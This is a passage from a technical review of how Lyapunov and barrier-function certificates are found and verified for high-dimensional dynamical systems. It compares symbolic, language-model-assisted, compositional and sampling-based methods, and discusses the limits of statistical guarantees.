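dReal checked their formula for a ten-variable system in 2 milliseconds, which shows that a simple V can be quick to check in ten dimensions. It doesn't show that searching through many kinds of formula solves the problem of high dimensions, because x₁² + … + x₁₀² is already a Lyapunov function for this system. The corresponding sum also works for their six-variable polynomial system. An engineer would try these sums first, and checking them takes almost no time, so neither example shows that high-dimensional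 systems need a flexible family of candidates. The search also took almost 18 hours, much longer than many of the neural checks it was meant to avoid, and their power-grid formula was short but not quick to check.

Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, search more systematically. They represent V as a tree, with an operation such as addition or multiplication at each branching point and a variable or constant at the end of each branch. A mixed-integer solver fills in the tree so that V is positive and falls along recorded trajectories. Whenever the solver finds a formula that fits the data, the program checks the conditions on the whole domain and stops if they hold.

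Writing even a simple V as a tree requires many choices in higher dimensions. A sum of two squares fits in a tree with 7 positions, but a sum of ten squares needs 63. With Mitrai and Tang's six operations, the number of yes-or-no choices rises from 39 to 879. The solver may have to try a large share of the combinations, so this method's search can also grow exponentially with the dimension.

Fu and colleagues reduce the search time by training a language model once and reusing it for every system. Their method, SLyM, works in four steps:

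1. A language model with two billion parameters reads the system's equations and proposes up to 50 lists of terms, such as x₁eˣ¹, x₁ and x₂², without coefficients.
2. A convex optimisation chooses the coefficients so that the conditions hold, as nearly as possible, at up to 2,000 sampled states.
3. A series of checks accepts or rejects the result.
4. If every proposal fails, a local search adds, removes or swaps one term at a time.

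After the first stage of training, the model solved 153 of 600 generated systems when it wrote complete formulas, and 297 when it proposed only the terms and left the coefficients to the optimiser.

Fu and colleagues gave every method 300 seconds per system and judged all the results with the same checks. The table shows how many systems each method solved:

| Method | Polynomial systems, 2–3 variables (of 200) | Polynomial systems, 2–5 variables (of 200) | Systems from the literature (of 109) |
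|---|---|---|---|
| LyZNet | 5 | 4 | 44 |
| FOSSIL | 15 | 8 | 50 |
| ANLC | 23 | 20 | 63 |
| SOSTOOLS (sums of squares) | 85 | 89 | 68 |
| SLyM | 111 | 107 | 92 |

When the set included systems with four and five variables, FOSSIL's successes fell by almost half, while those of SOSTOOLS and SLyM hardly changed. SOSTOOLS also beat all three neural tools on the systems from the literature, although it can't handle non-polynomial equations. Simple candidates therefore did better here, but the comparison doesn't extend to ten variables. It also counts only successes within a short time limit and doesn't measure the size of the certified region. A network might be worth the extra time if it certifies a larger region.

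Not all of the 92 accepted functions are certificates. Fu and colleagues check candidates with SMT solvers, dense sampling and a search for violations, and they count functions that passed only numerical screening as well as those verified formally. They also require only that V never increase, which proves stability but not convergence.

The literature systems may also be unusually easy for a language model. Even before special training, the model's proposals led to accepted functions for 78 of the 109 literature systems, compared with 126 of the 600 generated ones. Its original training data may have included some of the literature systems and their solutions.

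### Writing a proof instead of searching boxes

Cao and colleagues also use a language model to propose formulas, but they accept only formal proofs of the exact conditions, with no excluded ball. Depending on the condition, the program either tries an SMT solver first or goes straight to a second language model, which writes a proof in Lean. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

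One of their examples shows why a written proof can succeed where a solver fails. It is a barrier certificate for a system on the whole plane with a cosine in its equations. dReal needs a bounded domain, and the one solver that could handle the problem timed out. The remaining task was to show that the following quantity is positive on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1:

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (−7/5 + x₁²/5)·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)·x₂²

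On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7 and the last is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof used these inequalities and passed. A proof like this doesn't divide the plane into boxes, so its length depends on the formula's structure rather than the domain's volume.

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 stability and safety problems, and it proved 81. It succeeded on 66 of the 80 problems from the literature and on 15 of the 25 larger or harder problems that they added. Of the added problems, 18 have five or more state variables, so it must have solved at least eight of those.

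Combining solver and written proofs was most useful on the 14 systems that Cao and colleagues built from scratch. The program proved one of them using only SMT solvers, one using only Lean, and eight using both.

They also ran earlier methods on the problems each could handle, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. FOSSIL certified eight of 49 systems under its own conditions, and five of the eight certificates passed the strict recheck. LLM2Cert proved 38 of the same 49. The method of Zou and colleagues certified one system of seven, and that certificate failed the recheck. The time limit probably explains much of this, since their searches can take hours.

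The kind of formula strongly affected how well SMT solvers did. When Cao and colleagues gave the 81 finished certificates to SMT solvers alone, the solvers proved all 41 for polynomial systems, in an average of 1.65 seconds, but only 18 of the 40 for other systems. Raising the time limit from 30 seconds per condition to 15 minutes increased the total only from 58 to 59. The full method had already proved all 81 certificates, so success rates on new candidates would be lower.

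### A simpler V with a longer condition

Another way to keep V simple is to let it rise for a few steps, provided it falls over a longer period. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use this idea in discrete time. If x₁, …, x_M are now the next M states after x, their condition is

(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

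The weights σ₁, …, σ_M may depend on x, but they can't be negative and must average at least 1. With M = 1 and a weight of 1, this is the ordinary condition that V falls at every step.

A system that moves the state (a, b) to (2b, 0.3a) takes (0, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.6). The squared distance from the origin, V = a² + b², rises from 1 to 4 before falling to 0.36, so V fails the ordinary condition. But two steps always multiply the state by 0.6, so V satisfies the two-step condition with weights 0 and 2.

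The ordinary one-step condition would need a different function, such as V(x) + V(F(x)), where F(x) is the next state. Here this sum equals 1.09a² + 5b², which falls at every step. The two-step condition on the original V is exactly the one-step condition on this sum. A multi-step condition therefore moves some of the complexity out of V and into the condition.

Long and colleagues show the benefit on the system xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, where the controller chooses u to minimise the total of x² + u² over time, with the term k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. A smaller γ makes future terms count less, and the controller stabilises the system only if γ is above 1/3. A one-step method proves stability only for γ above 0.809. With two steps and the best weights, that threshold falls to 0.623, and with more steps it approaches 1/3.

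They also trained neural controllers together with V and report that the multi-step condition led to larger verified regions of attraction than the ordinary one. But the verifier has more to check, because the condition contains V at M + 1 states, the last of which comes from M successive applications of F. If F includes a controller with two hidden layers, a ten-step condition contains the equivalent of twenty hidden layers, and the bounds can loosen at each one. The proof must also show that the state stays in the domain while V is allowed to rise. In the example above, a trajectory that starts with V = 1 reaches V = 4, so a proof for the set V ≤ 1 has to cover a domain that extends twice as far as the set itself.

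## Can a large system be certified in small parts?

Splitting a system into parts, known as compositional verification, can make verification much faster if each part is stable on its own and the parts affect each other only weakly. Researchers have certified neural Lyapunov functions this way for a network with 20 state variables, and for networks with up to 150 state variables that contain many copies of the same part. The approach is much less useful for a single machine whose variables all depend on one another.

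### When two parts can be combined

Suppose the state splits into two parts, each with its own function, V₁ or V₂, that depends only on that part's variables. For each part, one proves that its function falls except for a limited push from the other part:

V₁′ ≤ −a₁V₁ + g₁₂V₂

V₂′ ≤ −a₂V₂ + g₂₁V₁

The rates a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each part returns to rest, and the gains g₁₂ and g₂₁ measure how strongly the parts disturb each other. The whole system is stable if

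g₁₂ · g₂₁ < a₁ · a₂

This is a small-gain condition. When it holds, there are levels p₁ and p₂ with a₁p₁ > g₁₂p₂ and a₂p₂ > g₂₁p₁. Consider all states where V₁ ≤ p₁ and V₂ ≤ p₂. If V₁ reaches p₁, its derivative is at most −a₁p₁ + g₁₂p₂, which is negative, so V₁ can't rise further. The same argument applies to V₂, so trajectories can't leave the set. Trajectories also converge, because V₁ and V₂ never exceed the solution of the linear equations obtained by replacing each ≤ with =, and that solution shrinks to zero.

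The pair (V₁, V₂) is a vector Lyapunov function, an idea from the 1960s. A suitable weighted sum of V₁ and V₂ would also be an ordinary Lyapunov function. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) prefer the pair in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* because it lets the state of each part be anywhere in that part's sublevel set, regardless of where the other part's state is within its own.

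For example, take two copies of the spiralling system from the section on ReLU networks and link them with strength k:

x₁′ = −x₁ + ½x₂ + ky₁, x₂′ = −½x₁ − x₂

y₁′ = −y₁ + ½y₂ + kx₁, y₂′ = −½y₁ − y₂

With V₁ = x₁² + x₂², the derivative is V₁′ = −2V₁ + 2kx₁y₁. Since 2x₁y₁ is at most x₁² + y₁², both parts have a = 2 − k and g = k. For k = 0.5, the product of the gains is 0.25 and the product of the rates is 2.25, so the system is stable. For k = 1.1, the products are 1.21 and 0.81, so the test fails.

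A system that fails the test can still be stable. This one fails from k = 1 upwards but is stable for k up to 1.25. If the link in the third equation is −kx₁ instead of kx₁, the coupling terms cancel in V₁ + V₂, which then falls at the same rate for every k, so the system is stable for every k. The test still fails from k = 1 upwards because it uses only the size of each coupling term and ignores its sign.

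### Five small checks or one large one

Splitting a system into parts reduces the number of boxes the verifier has to check. If it needs ten intervals along every axis, a ten-dimensional check takes 10 billion boxes, while five two-dimensional checks take 500 in total. The verifier also has to bound the coupling between parts. If each coupling term involves only two parts, bounding it is a four-dimensional check with 10,000 boxes. Five parts have at most 20 such links, counting each direction separately, so the total is about 200,000 boxes, roughly 50,000 times fewer than for the whole system. Adding a sixth two-dimensional part would add about 100,000 boxes to the split check but would multiply the number for the whole system by 100.

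Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, compared the two approaches on a system with ten state variables. It consists of five copies of the same two-variable spiral, linked by four small quadratic terms, such as −0.1x₉² in the equation for x₁. They used quadratic functions, not neural networks, and checked them with dReal on a laptop. The times are in seconds:

| Range of each variable | Whole system | Five 2-D parts |
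|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| −4 to 4 | 4.30 | 0.12 |
| −10 to 10 | no result after 43,200 | 2.07 |

On the largest domain, the check of the whole system ran for 12 hours without an answer, while checking it in parts took two seconds. Splitting the system into ten single-variable parts also worked and took under half a minute.

On the two smaller domains, the condition that dReal checks holds with a clear margin all the way to the edge. On the largest, it stops holding at a distance of 5, so dReal has to find a limit where the margin falls to zero. This probably explains much of the increase in time.

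Splitting also gave a larger certified region. With variables between −4 and 4, the single check certified a ten-dimensional ball of radius 4. The split check certified every state in which each part lies in a disc of radius 4, a region with 120 times the volume.

Even the split check certified a smaller region than it could have. On the largest domain it certified discs of radius 5, but a short calculation gives almost 10. If the part furthest from rest is at distance r, its own dynamics pull it inwards at speed r, while a link can push it outwards at 0.1r² at most, so the pull is stronger whenever r is below 10. The tool stopped at 5 because it bounds the slope of the coupling term, 0.2r, rather than its size.

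This example is therefore good evidence for splitting but provides little evidence about neural functions. Liu and colleagues also verified neural networks with a restricted structure on this system, but the certified regions were smaller than with the quadratic functions.

### Ten oscillators with neural functions

The other 2024 paper tests neural functions on a harder network of ten Van der Pol oscillators, with 20 state variables in total. Liu and colleagues trained a separate tanh neural network for each oscillator, ignoring its coupling to the others. They then used dReal to find a constant limit on how much each neighbour could raise an oscillator's V, and checked that V falls by more than the sum of these limits.

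V falls more slowly closer to the equilibrium, but the limits are constant, so this check shows only that every oscillator moves from its starting sublevel set to a smaller one. The method repeats the check with smaller and smaller sets. Close to the equilibrium, it switches to quadratic functions and a version of the small-gain condition for systems with many parts.

The certified sets had to be much smaller than for isolated oscillators. The table shows the fraction to which Liu and colleagues had to reduce each oscillator's original level of V, in two networks with different numbers of links:

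| Links | Hidden layers per oscillator | Level kept | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 2 of 20 neurons | 27% | 5.1 hours |
| Fewer | 2 of 30 neurons | 33% | 10.7 hours |
| Fewer | 3 of 10 neurons | 29% | 12.9 hours |
| More | 2 of 20 neurons | 0% (failed) | 0.8 hours |
| More | 2 of 30 neurons | 23% | 10.0 hours |
| More | 3 of 10 neurons | 21% | 9.9 hours |

Polynomials from the sum-of-squares method did worse, keeping 15% with fewer links and 9% with more.

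These losses multiply across the parts. For a quadratic function of two variables, the area of a sublevel set is proportional to its level. If that held here, keeping 33% for each of ten oscillators would leave about 0.0015% of the original volume. Some of the loss may be real, because coupling can shrink the true region of attraction. But some may come from the check itself, which assumes that every neighbour is in its worst state at once, and that may never happen.

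Verification is also slow, even for such small parts. Checking a single isolated oscillator takes about one minute for a network with two layers of 20 neurons and 33 minutes for one with three layers of ten. The full procedure takes hours because it tries many levels and repeats the checks for each one.

### Reusing a proof for identical parts

If many parts of a system are identical, one proof can cover all of them. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from one agent to the next. In a line of cars, for instance, slight braking at the front should not cause a traffic jam further back.

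This method works in discrete time. At each step, an agent's new V must be at most a weighted sum of its own V and its neighbours' V, plus a term for outside disturbances. The weights for each agent must add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin. Without disturbances, the largest V in the network then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, however many agents there are.

Each condition involves only one agent and its neighbours. If two agents have the same dynamics, controller and surroundings, their conditions are identical and the verifier needs to check only one. The table gives verification times in seconds. Runs timed out if training and verification together took more than four hours:

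| System | Agents | State variables | Every agent checked | Proofs reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 20 | 138 | 41 |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | 100 | timed out | 47 |
| Drone formation | 6 | 36 | timed out | 785 |
| Drone formation | 20 | 120 | timed out | 791 |
| Microgrid | 10 | 30 | timed out | 521 |
| Microgrid | 50 | 150 | timed out | 614 |

The time hardly changes as agents are added, but the individual parts are no easier to check. Each drone is still a single block of six variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its model leaves out the tilt and rotation that make a full quadrotor difficult.

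The guarantee also assumes that the operating region is bounded and that matching agents have exactly the same dynamics, although Zhou and colleagues prove a version that allows limited variation if V is convex. The verifier checks a neural model of each agent's motion, so the proof needs a known limit on how sharply the real dynamics can change and measurements of the model's error on a grid. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the dimension of each part. For a drone and one neighbour, a grid with ten points along each of the 12 axes has a trillion points.

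To allow for the model's error, Zhou and colleagues also require each V to fall by an extra fixed margin. Without a disturbance, this is impossible at the equilibrium, because every V is already zero there and would have to become negative. The condition can hold only outside some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so it proves only practical stability for the real system.

Their rule for transferring a proof to another network also requires matching every agent in the new network with a different agent in the verified one, so the new network can't be larger. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) removes this restriction by matching each agent's neighbourhood separately. A proof for a short line of cars can then cover a longer one.

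The 2026 paper also adds communication delays, which make each part much larger because the check has to include past states. With reuse, the platoon took 385 seconds for ten vehicles and 377 for 50. Without it, ten vehicles took 4,753 seconds and 50 timed out after five hours. Even with reuse, every run timed out unless Zhou and colleagues also limited the check to histories that the system could reach from its starting states.

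Raising the longest delay from one step to five hardly changed these times, which is surprising because, for a drone with six state variables and one neighbour, the local history grows from 24 variables to 72. The proof requires a uniform grid over that history, which is feasible only if the reachable ranges are so narrow that most axes need just one grid point.

Many real networks are less regular than these. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) describes the symmetry assumption in an earlier neural method as restrictive. It also points out that the method produced only candidates, which an SMT solver still had to check.

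### A small network can still be hard to verify

Splitting also reduces the size of the network needed to represent V. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, considers systems with a Lyapunov function that is a sum of functions of at most d variables each. A small-gain condition guarantees that such a sum exists. To approximate it with error ε in n dimensions, a network needs a number of neurons proportional to at most

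n^(d+1) / ε^d

With this structure, the number of neurons grows polynomially with the state dimension, but still exponentially with the size of the largest part. Without it, the number can grow like 1/εⁿ, where n is the state dimension and ε is the error. For ten dimensions, parts of two variables and an error of 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 neurons with the structure and 10 billion without it, ignoring constant factors.

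This result concerns the size of the network, not the computation needed for a proof. A shorter paper, *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (Grüne, 2020), limits the claim to storage. The theorem also bounds only the error in V and not in the gradient that determines V′.

The ten-variable system that LyZNet later checked comes from Grüne's work, but in his experiment he first mixed the variables with a random matrix, which hid the system's five parts. His network has a first layer that can learn to undo the mixing. Training took 266 seconds, and the resulting function met the conditions almost exactly at 400,000 test points. Yet Grüne writes that it was unclear how to verify such a function rigorously, and that higher dimensions would need new methods.

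LyZNet's two-second proof applies to the unmixed equations, so it doesn't fill this gap. To split the mixed system, a verifier would first need a change of coordinates that separates the parts again.

### Systems that do not split

For most systems, someone has to choose the parts. LyZNet can carry out a split automatically, but Liu and colleagues say the user still assigns the structure. They suggest training networks to find it.

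Some systems have no useful split. A pendulum's angle and velocity can't be separate parts, because the angle changes only through the velocity. If the velocity is held at zero, the angle stays where it is, so its rate a₁ is zero and no gain is small enough. The coupling makes the pendulum stable, but the small-gain condition treats coupling only as a disturbance.

A quadrotor has the same problem on a larger scale. It has to tilt to correct its horizontal position, so horizontal position, horizontal velocity, tilt and rotation rate belong in one block. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, probably only height and vertical velocity could be separated from the rest, and only if the controller handles them independently. That would still leave a block of four variables, the same number as in the cartpole, where a neural V can be slow to check.

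## What is still guaranteed when exact checking is given up?

When a system doesn't split into small parts and a full check would take too long, engineers can still prove something weaker, such as that the state never leaves a certain set. They can also search for violations or simulate many trajectories, but finding no violations or seeing every simulated trajectory converge is not a proof.

Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of verification: formal proof, a gradient search for violations, and simulated trajectories. Each one works on larger systems than the one before but is more empirical. The table splits formal proof into two rows because their proof for the planar quadrotor covers only a thin band:

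| What passed | What it establishes | Largest system that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on nearly the whole region | Every trajectory reaches a tiny core around the equilibrium and stays there | Cartpole, 4 variables |
| Proof on a thin band | No trajectory leaves the set inside the band | Planar quadrotor, 6 variables |
| Gradient search | This search found no violation | Three systems with 6 variables |
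| Simulated trajectories | Failures are rare among starting states like those sampled | Three-dimensional quadrotor, 12 variables |

### A proof on a thin band

Both proofs use the same theorem. It assumes that, for two levels c₁ < c₂, V decreases at every state where its value is between them, and that the system moves inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the edge of the domain. Every trajectory that starts in V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

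For the quadrotor the two levels were almost equal, so the theorem shows little more than that the state can't get out. In continuous time the band between the levels can be arbitrarily thin, but in discrete time the state could jump across it.

A system that never comes to rest can pass this check. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, let

r′ = r(1 − r²), θ′ = 1

With V = r², the Lie derivative is 2r²(1 − r²), which is −24 at r = 2. A thin band around V = 4 therefore passes the check, and no trajectory that starts within a distance of 2 from the equilibrium ever goes beyond that distance. But unless a trajectory starts exactly at the equilibrium, it ends up circling it at a distance of 1 forever.

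The result is still useful if every state in the set is harmless, because the proof then guarantees safety, much as a barrier certificate does. But verification gets harder as the dimension grows even when only a thin band has to be checked. A thin band in n dimensions is close to an (n − 1)-dimensional surface, so if the verifier needs ten boxes along each axis, restricting the check to the band reduces the number of boxes by only about a factor of ten.

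### What a million trajectories show

Suppose a fraction p of starting states lead to failure. The chance that N independent trajectories all converge is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below 5% if p is more than about 3/N. So after a million successes, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3 in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that the drug is harmless.

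This calculation doesn't involve the number of state variables, which is why the method scales well. Raising the confidence to 99.99% increases the bound only to about 9 in a million.

Li and colleagues simulated trajectories of the three-dimensional quadrotor. If the starting states were independent, the bound applies, but only to states drawn in the same way. A gust of wind or a sensor fault may put the quadrotor in states that the sampling rarely produced. The bound also covers only simulated behavior, which is computed in finite time steps over a limited duration.

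In high dimensions, a set of states that fills only three millionths of the region's volume can still be wide. If the samples are uniform, the failing states could fill a copy of the region shrunk to 0.17% of its width in two dimensions, 12% in six and 35% in twelve. A compact pocket that wide would probably show up in practice, because trajectories from elsewhere would have to go around it, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

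The same rule applies to a gradient search with independent random starts. If 10,000 starts find no violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 10,000 starts would lead to one. This limits how often this search finds violations, but not how large or severe they are.

### How trajectories can converge while V rises

The twelve-variable quadrotor passed the trajectory test even though a longer search often found states where V was rising. There is no contradiction, because the Lyapunov conditions are sufficient for convergence but a particular V doesn't have to meet them. Take the system x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, in which every trajectory converges to the origin. For V = x₁² + x₂²,

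V′ = −2x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

The derivative of V along trajectories is +4 at the state (1, 1), and it is positive on a third of the plane. A million simulated trajectories would all converge, yet V would fail the check. Its sublevel sets would also be misleading, because trajectories can leave them. A trajectory from (0, 1) starts at distance 1 from the origin and moves out to 1.52 before it turns back.

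V can still bound where trajectories end up if the regions where it violates the decrease condition are small enough. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) considers a band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ in which V falls at a rate of at least aV, except in some patches. It assumes that the band contains no equilibrium and that V never rises faster than a·c₁. If each patch has a small enough volume, trajectories that start with V a little below c₂ stay in the region V ≤ c₂ and end up with V at most a little above c₁.

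The proof uses the fact that V′ can't change abruptly, so any state where V rises is surrounded by a ball of a certain minimum size in which V doesn't fall fast enough. If V keeps rising along a trajectory, these balls form a tube inside the region where V doesn't fall fast enough. When that region is small, the tube must be short, so V can rise only briefly before it has to fall again.

This result also weakens as the dimension grows. The "little" in the theorem includes the steepest slope of V times the radius of a ball with the same volume as the largest patch. For a volume of 10⁻¹², that radius is 0.0000006 in two dimensions but about 0.1 in twelve. The theorem may explain why the quadrotor's trajectories converge, but using it as a proof would require a bound on the volume of every patch, and random sampling can provide such a bound only with some level of confidence.

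### Checking the conditions at random states

Another option is to sample states and test the certificate's conditions directly. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for systems with random noise. Their certificate is a Lyapunov-like function that gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe set. They train a network, freeze its hidden layers, and then choose the d parameters of the output layer so that the conditions hold at all N sampled states. With confidence 1 − δ, the conditions then fail on at most a fraction ε of states if

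N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d) / ε

The formula includes d because the same samples both choose the function and test it, whereas the rule of three assumes that the function was fixed beforehand. For ε = 3 in a million and 95% confidence, a fixed function needs one million samples. If the samples are also used to choose 100 parameters, the formula requires about 69 million. The theorem also requires a convex problem, which is why Kong and colleagues adjust only the output layer.

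With a million samples, their method took 94 seconds on a ten-variable system to establish, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of states. Their other method, which splits the domain into boxes and gives a full proof, took almost 32 hours on a five-variable system of the same type. Apart from the noise, these systems are linear, so they are not a hard test of either method.

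The set of possible violations, which Kong and colleagues describe as very small, is small by volume but could still extend far along every axis. In ten dimensions, 0.013% of a box's volume is enough for a smaller box that spans 41% of each axis. A small share of states can also affect a large share of trajectories, and a violation affects all of them if they all pass through the same small area on their way to the goal.

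*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) uses conformal prediction, another sampling method, to get a similar guarantee for learned Lyapunov and barrier functions.

Samples can also give a real proof if we know a limit on how fast V′ can change between them. Hsieh and colleagues certify black-box systems this way. But the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the dimension, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*.

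### Estimating the worst violation with SCORE

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the largest value of V′ rather than the share of states where it is positive. Their method works as follows:

1. Leave out a small sublevel set around the equilibrium that another method has already certified.
2. Start many searches at random states in the rest of the region. Each search repeatedly moves in the direction that raises V′, with some random noise, and returns to the region if it steps outside.
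3. Group the final values of V′ into blocks and keep only the largest value in each block.
4. Fit a curve with three parameters to these maxima and calculate where it ends.
5. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence limit for that endpoint. Accept V if the limit is negative and the curve fits the data well.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of records and rare events. Under general conditions, the maxima of large samples follow one of three types of distribution, and only one type has a finite upper end. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário, 2014) applies this theory to the ages of the oldest women on record to estimate an upper limit on lifespan.

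Zanotta and colleagues prove that V′ belongs to the type with a finite end, assuming that V′ has isolated peaks rather than plateaus and that the samples follow the distribution the noisy search would settle into if it ran forever. The blocks must also be large enough for the theory to apply.

The stated confidence level depends on all of this. If the samples' actual distribution differs from the ideal one by 1%, a confidence of 99.99% can fall as low as 98.99%, and in general nobody knows how large the difference is. The goodness-of-fit test can't reveal the difference either. Suppose V′ has a broad peak at −0.1 and a narrow one at +0.2 that no search reaches. The maxima could still fit a curve that ends near −0.1 well, and SCORE would accept an invalid V. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

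High dimensions also make the endpoint harder to estimate. Near a rounded peak in n dimensions, the chance that a sample comes within z of the maximum is proportional to z^(n/2). Halving the gap between the best sample and the true maximum takes twice as many samples in two dimensions, 8 times as many in six and about 10⁷⁵ times as many in 500. Less noise brings the samples closer to a peak, but makes it harder for a search to leave one that isn't the highest.

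In 500 dimensions, the estimate therefore relies heavily on extrapolation. The curve's shape parameter should be −2/n, or −0.004. At zero, the curve has no endpoint, and Fraga Alves and colleagues found that their endpoint estimator converges very slowly when the parameter is close to zero.

### The 500-dimensional run

Zanotta and colleagues compared SCORE with four methods that give proofs. The table shows the largest system for which each method accepted a candidate within ten minutes:

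| Method | Largest state dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation for the ideal V, with an SMT solver | 2 | Proof |
| Input-convex network, with an SMT solver | 2 | Proof |
| Shallow neural V, with an SMT solver | 10 | Proof |
| Sums of squares | 20 | Proof |
| SCORE | 500 | Estimate at a nominal 99.99% confidence |

The test system was linear, x′ = Mx, with a dense matrix M that makes every trajectory converge. Such a system doesn't need a statistical method, because solving the matrix equation from the first section, here MᵀP + PM = −Q, gives a Lyapunov function, xᵀPx, that proves convergence from every starting state. For 500 variables, P has 125,250 unknown entries, which a standard solver can find in seconds.

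A linear system is also unusually easy to search. If V is quadratic, V′ has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, so there is little danger of missing a violation. The run shows that the search and the curve fitting are fast with 500 variables, but not that the answer would be reliable for a nonlinear system of that size.

On its nonlinear test, the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator, SCORE accepted a smaller region than sums of squares did and gave a weaker, statistical guarantee. Sums of squares certified 95% of the true region of attraction with a polynomial V. With the same V, SCORE accepted 83% at 99% confidence, and with a V from its own training method it accepted 37%.

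### Is a small risk acceptable?

Defenders of these methods argue that an answer with a measured risk of error is better than no answer. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled guarantee is weaker than a proof, but they consider it a principled way to check systems too large for one. Zanotta and colleagues also start from the view that exact certification of large, dense nonlinear systems is infeasible.

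Critics reply that a certificate is supposed to exclude even rare violations. Samari and colleagues say that sampling suits simulators and cases where a small probability of violation is acceptable, but it can't rule out rare, critical failures. Eliminating the risk would take infinitely many samples.

Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar argument. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a score that uses extreme value theory to estimate how much an image must change before a classifier makes a mistake. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds the input in tiny steps, which makes the classifier's output flat almost everywhere. Randomly sampled slopes are then zero, and CLEVER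 rates a fragile classifier as robust without any warning.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that if many points around an image are sampled, some will likely fall outside such flat areas, but it treats rounding as a case that needs separate work. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists CLEVER as a method for estimating a network's steepest slope. A controller that reaches its output limits can create flat areas by accident, even though control engineers have no reason to hide slopes on purpose.

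The critics have the better case when the guarantee is meant to replace a proof, because the violations that remain after counterexample-guided training are the ones sampling is most likely to miss. The acceptable risk also depends on how often people use the system. At a rate of 3 failures per million flights, a fleet that makes a million flights a day would have about three failures a day.

For a system too large for a full proof, combining the methods makes sense, as Li and colleagues did on the planar quadrotor. If the search and the simulations missed something, the quadrotor may never settle into a hover, but in the model it still can't leave the set inside the band.
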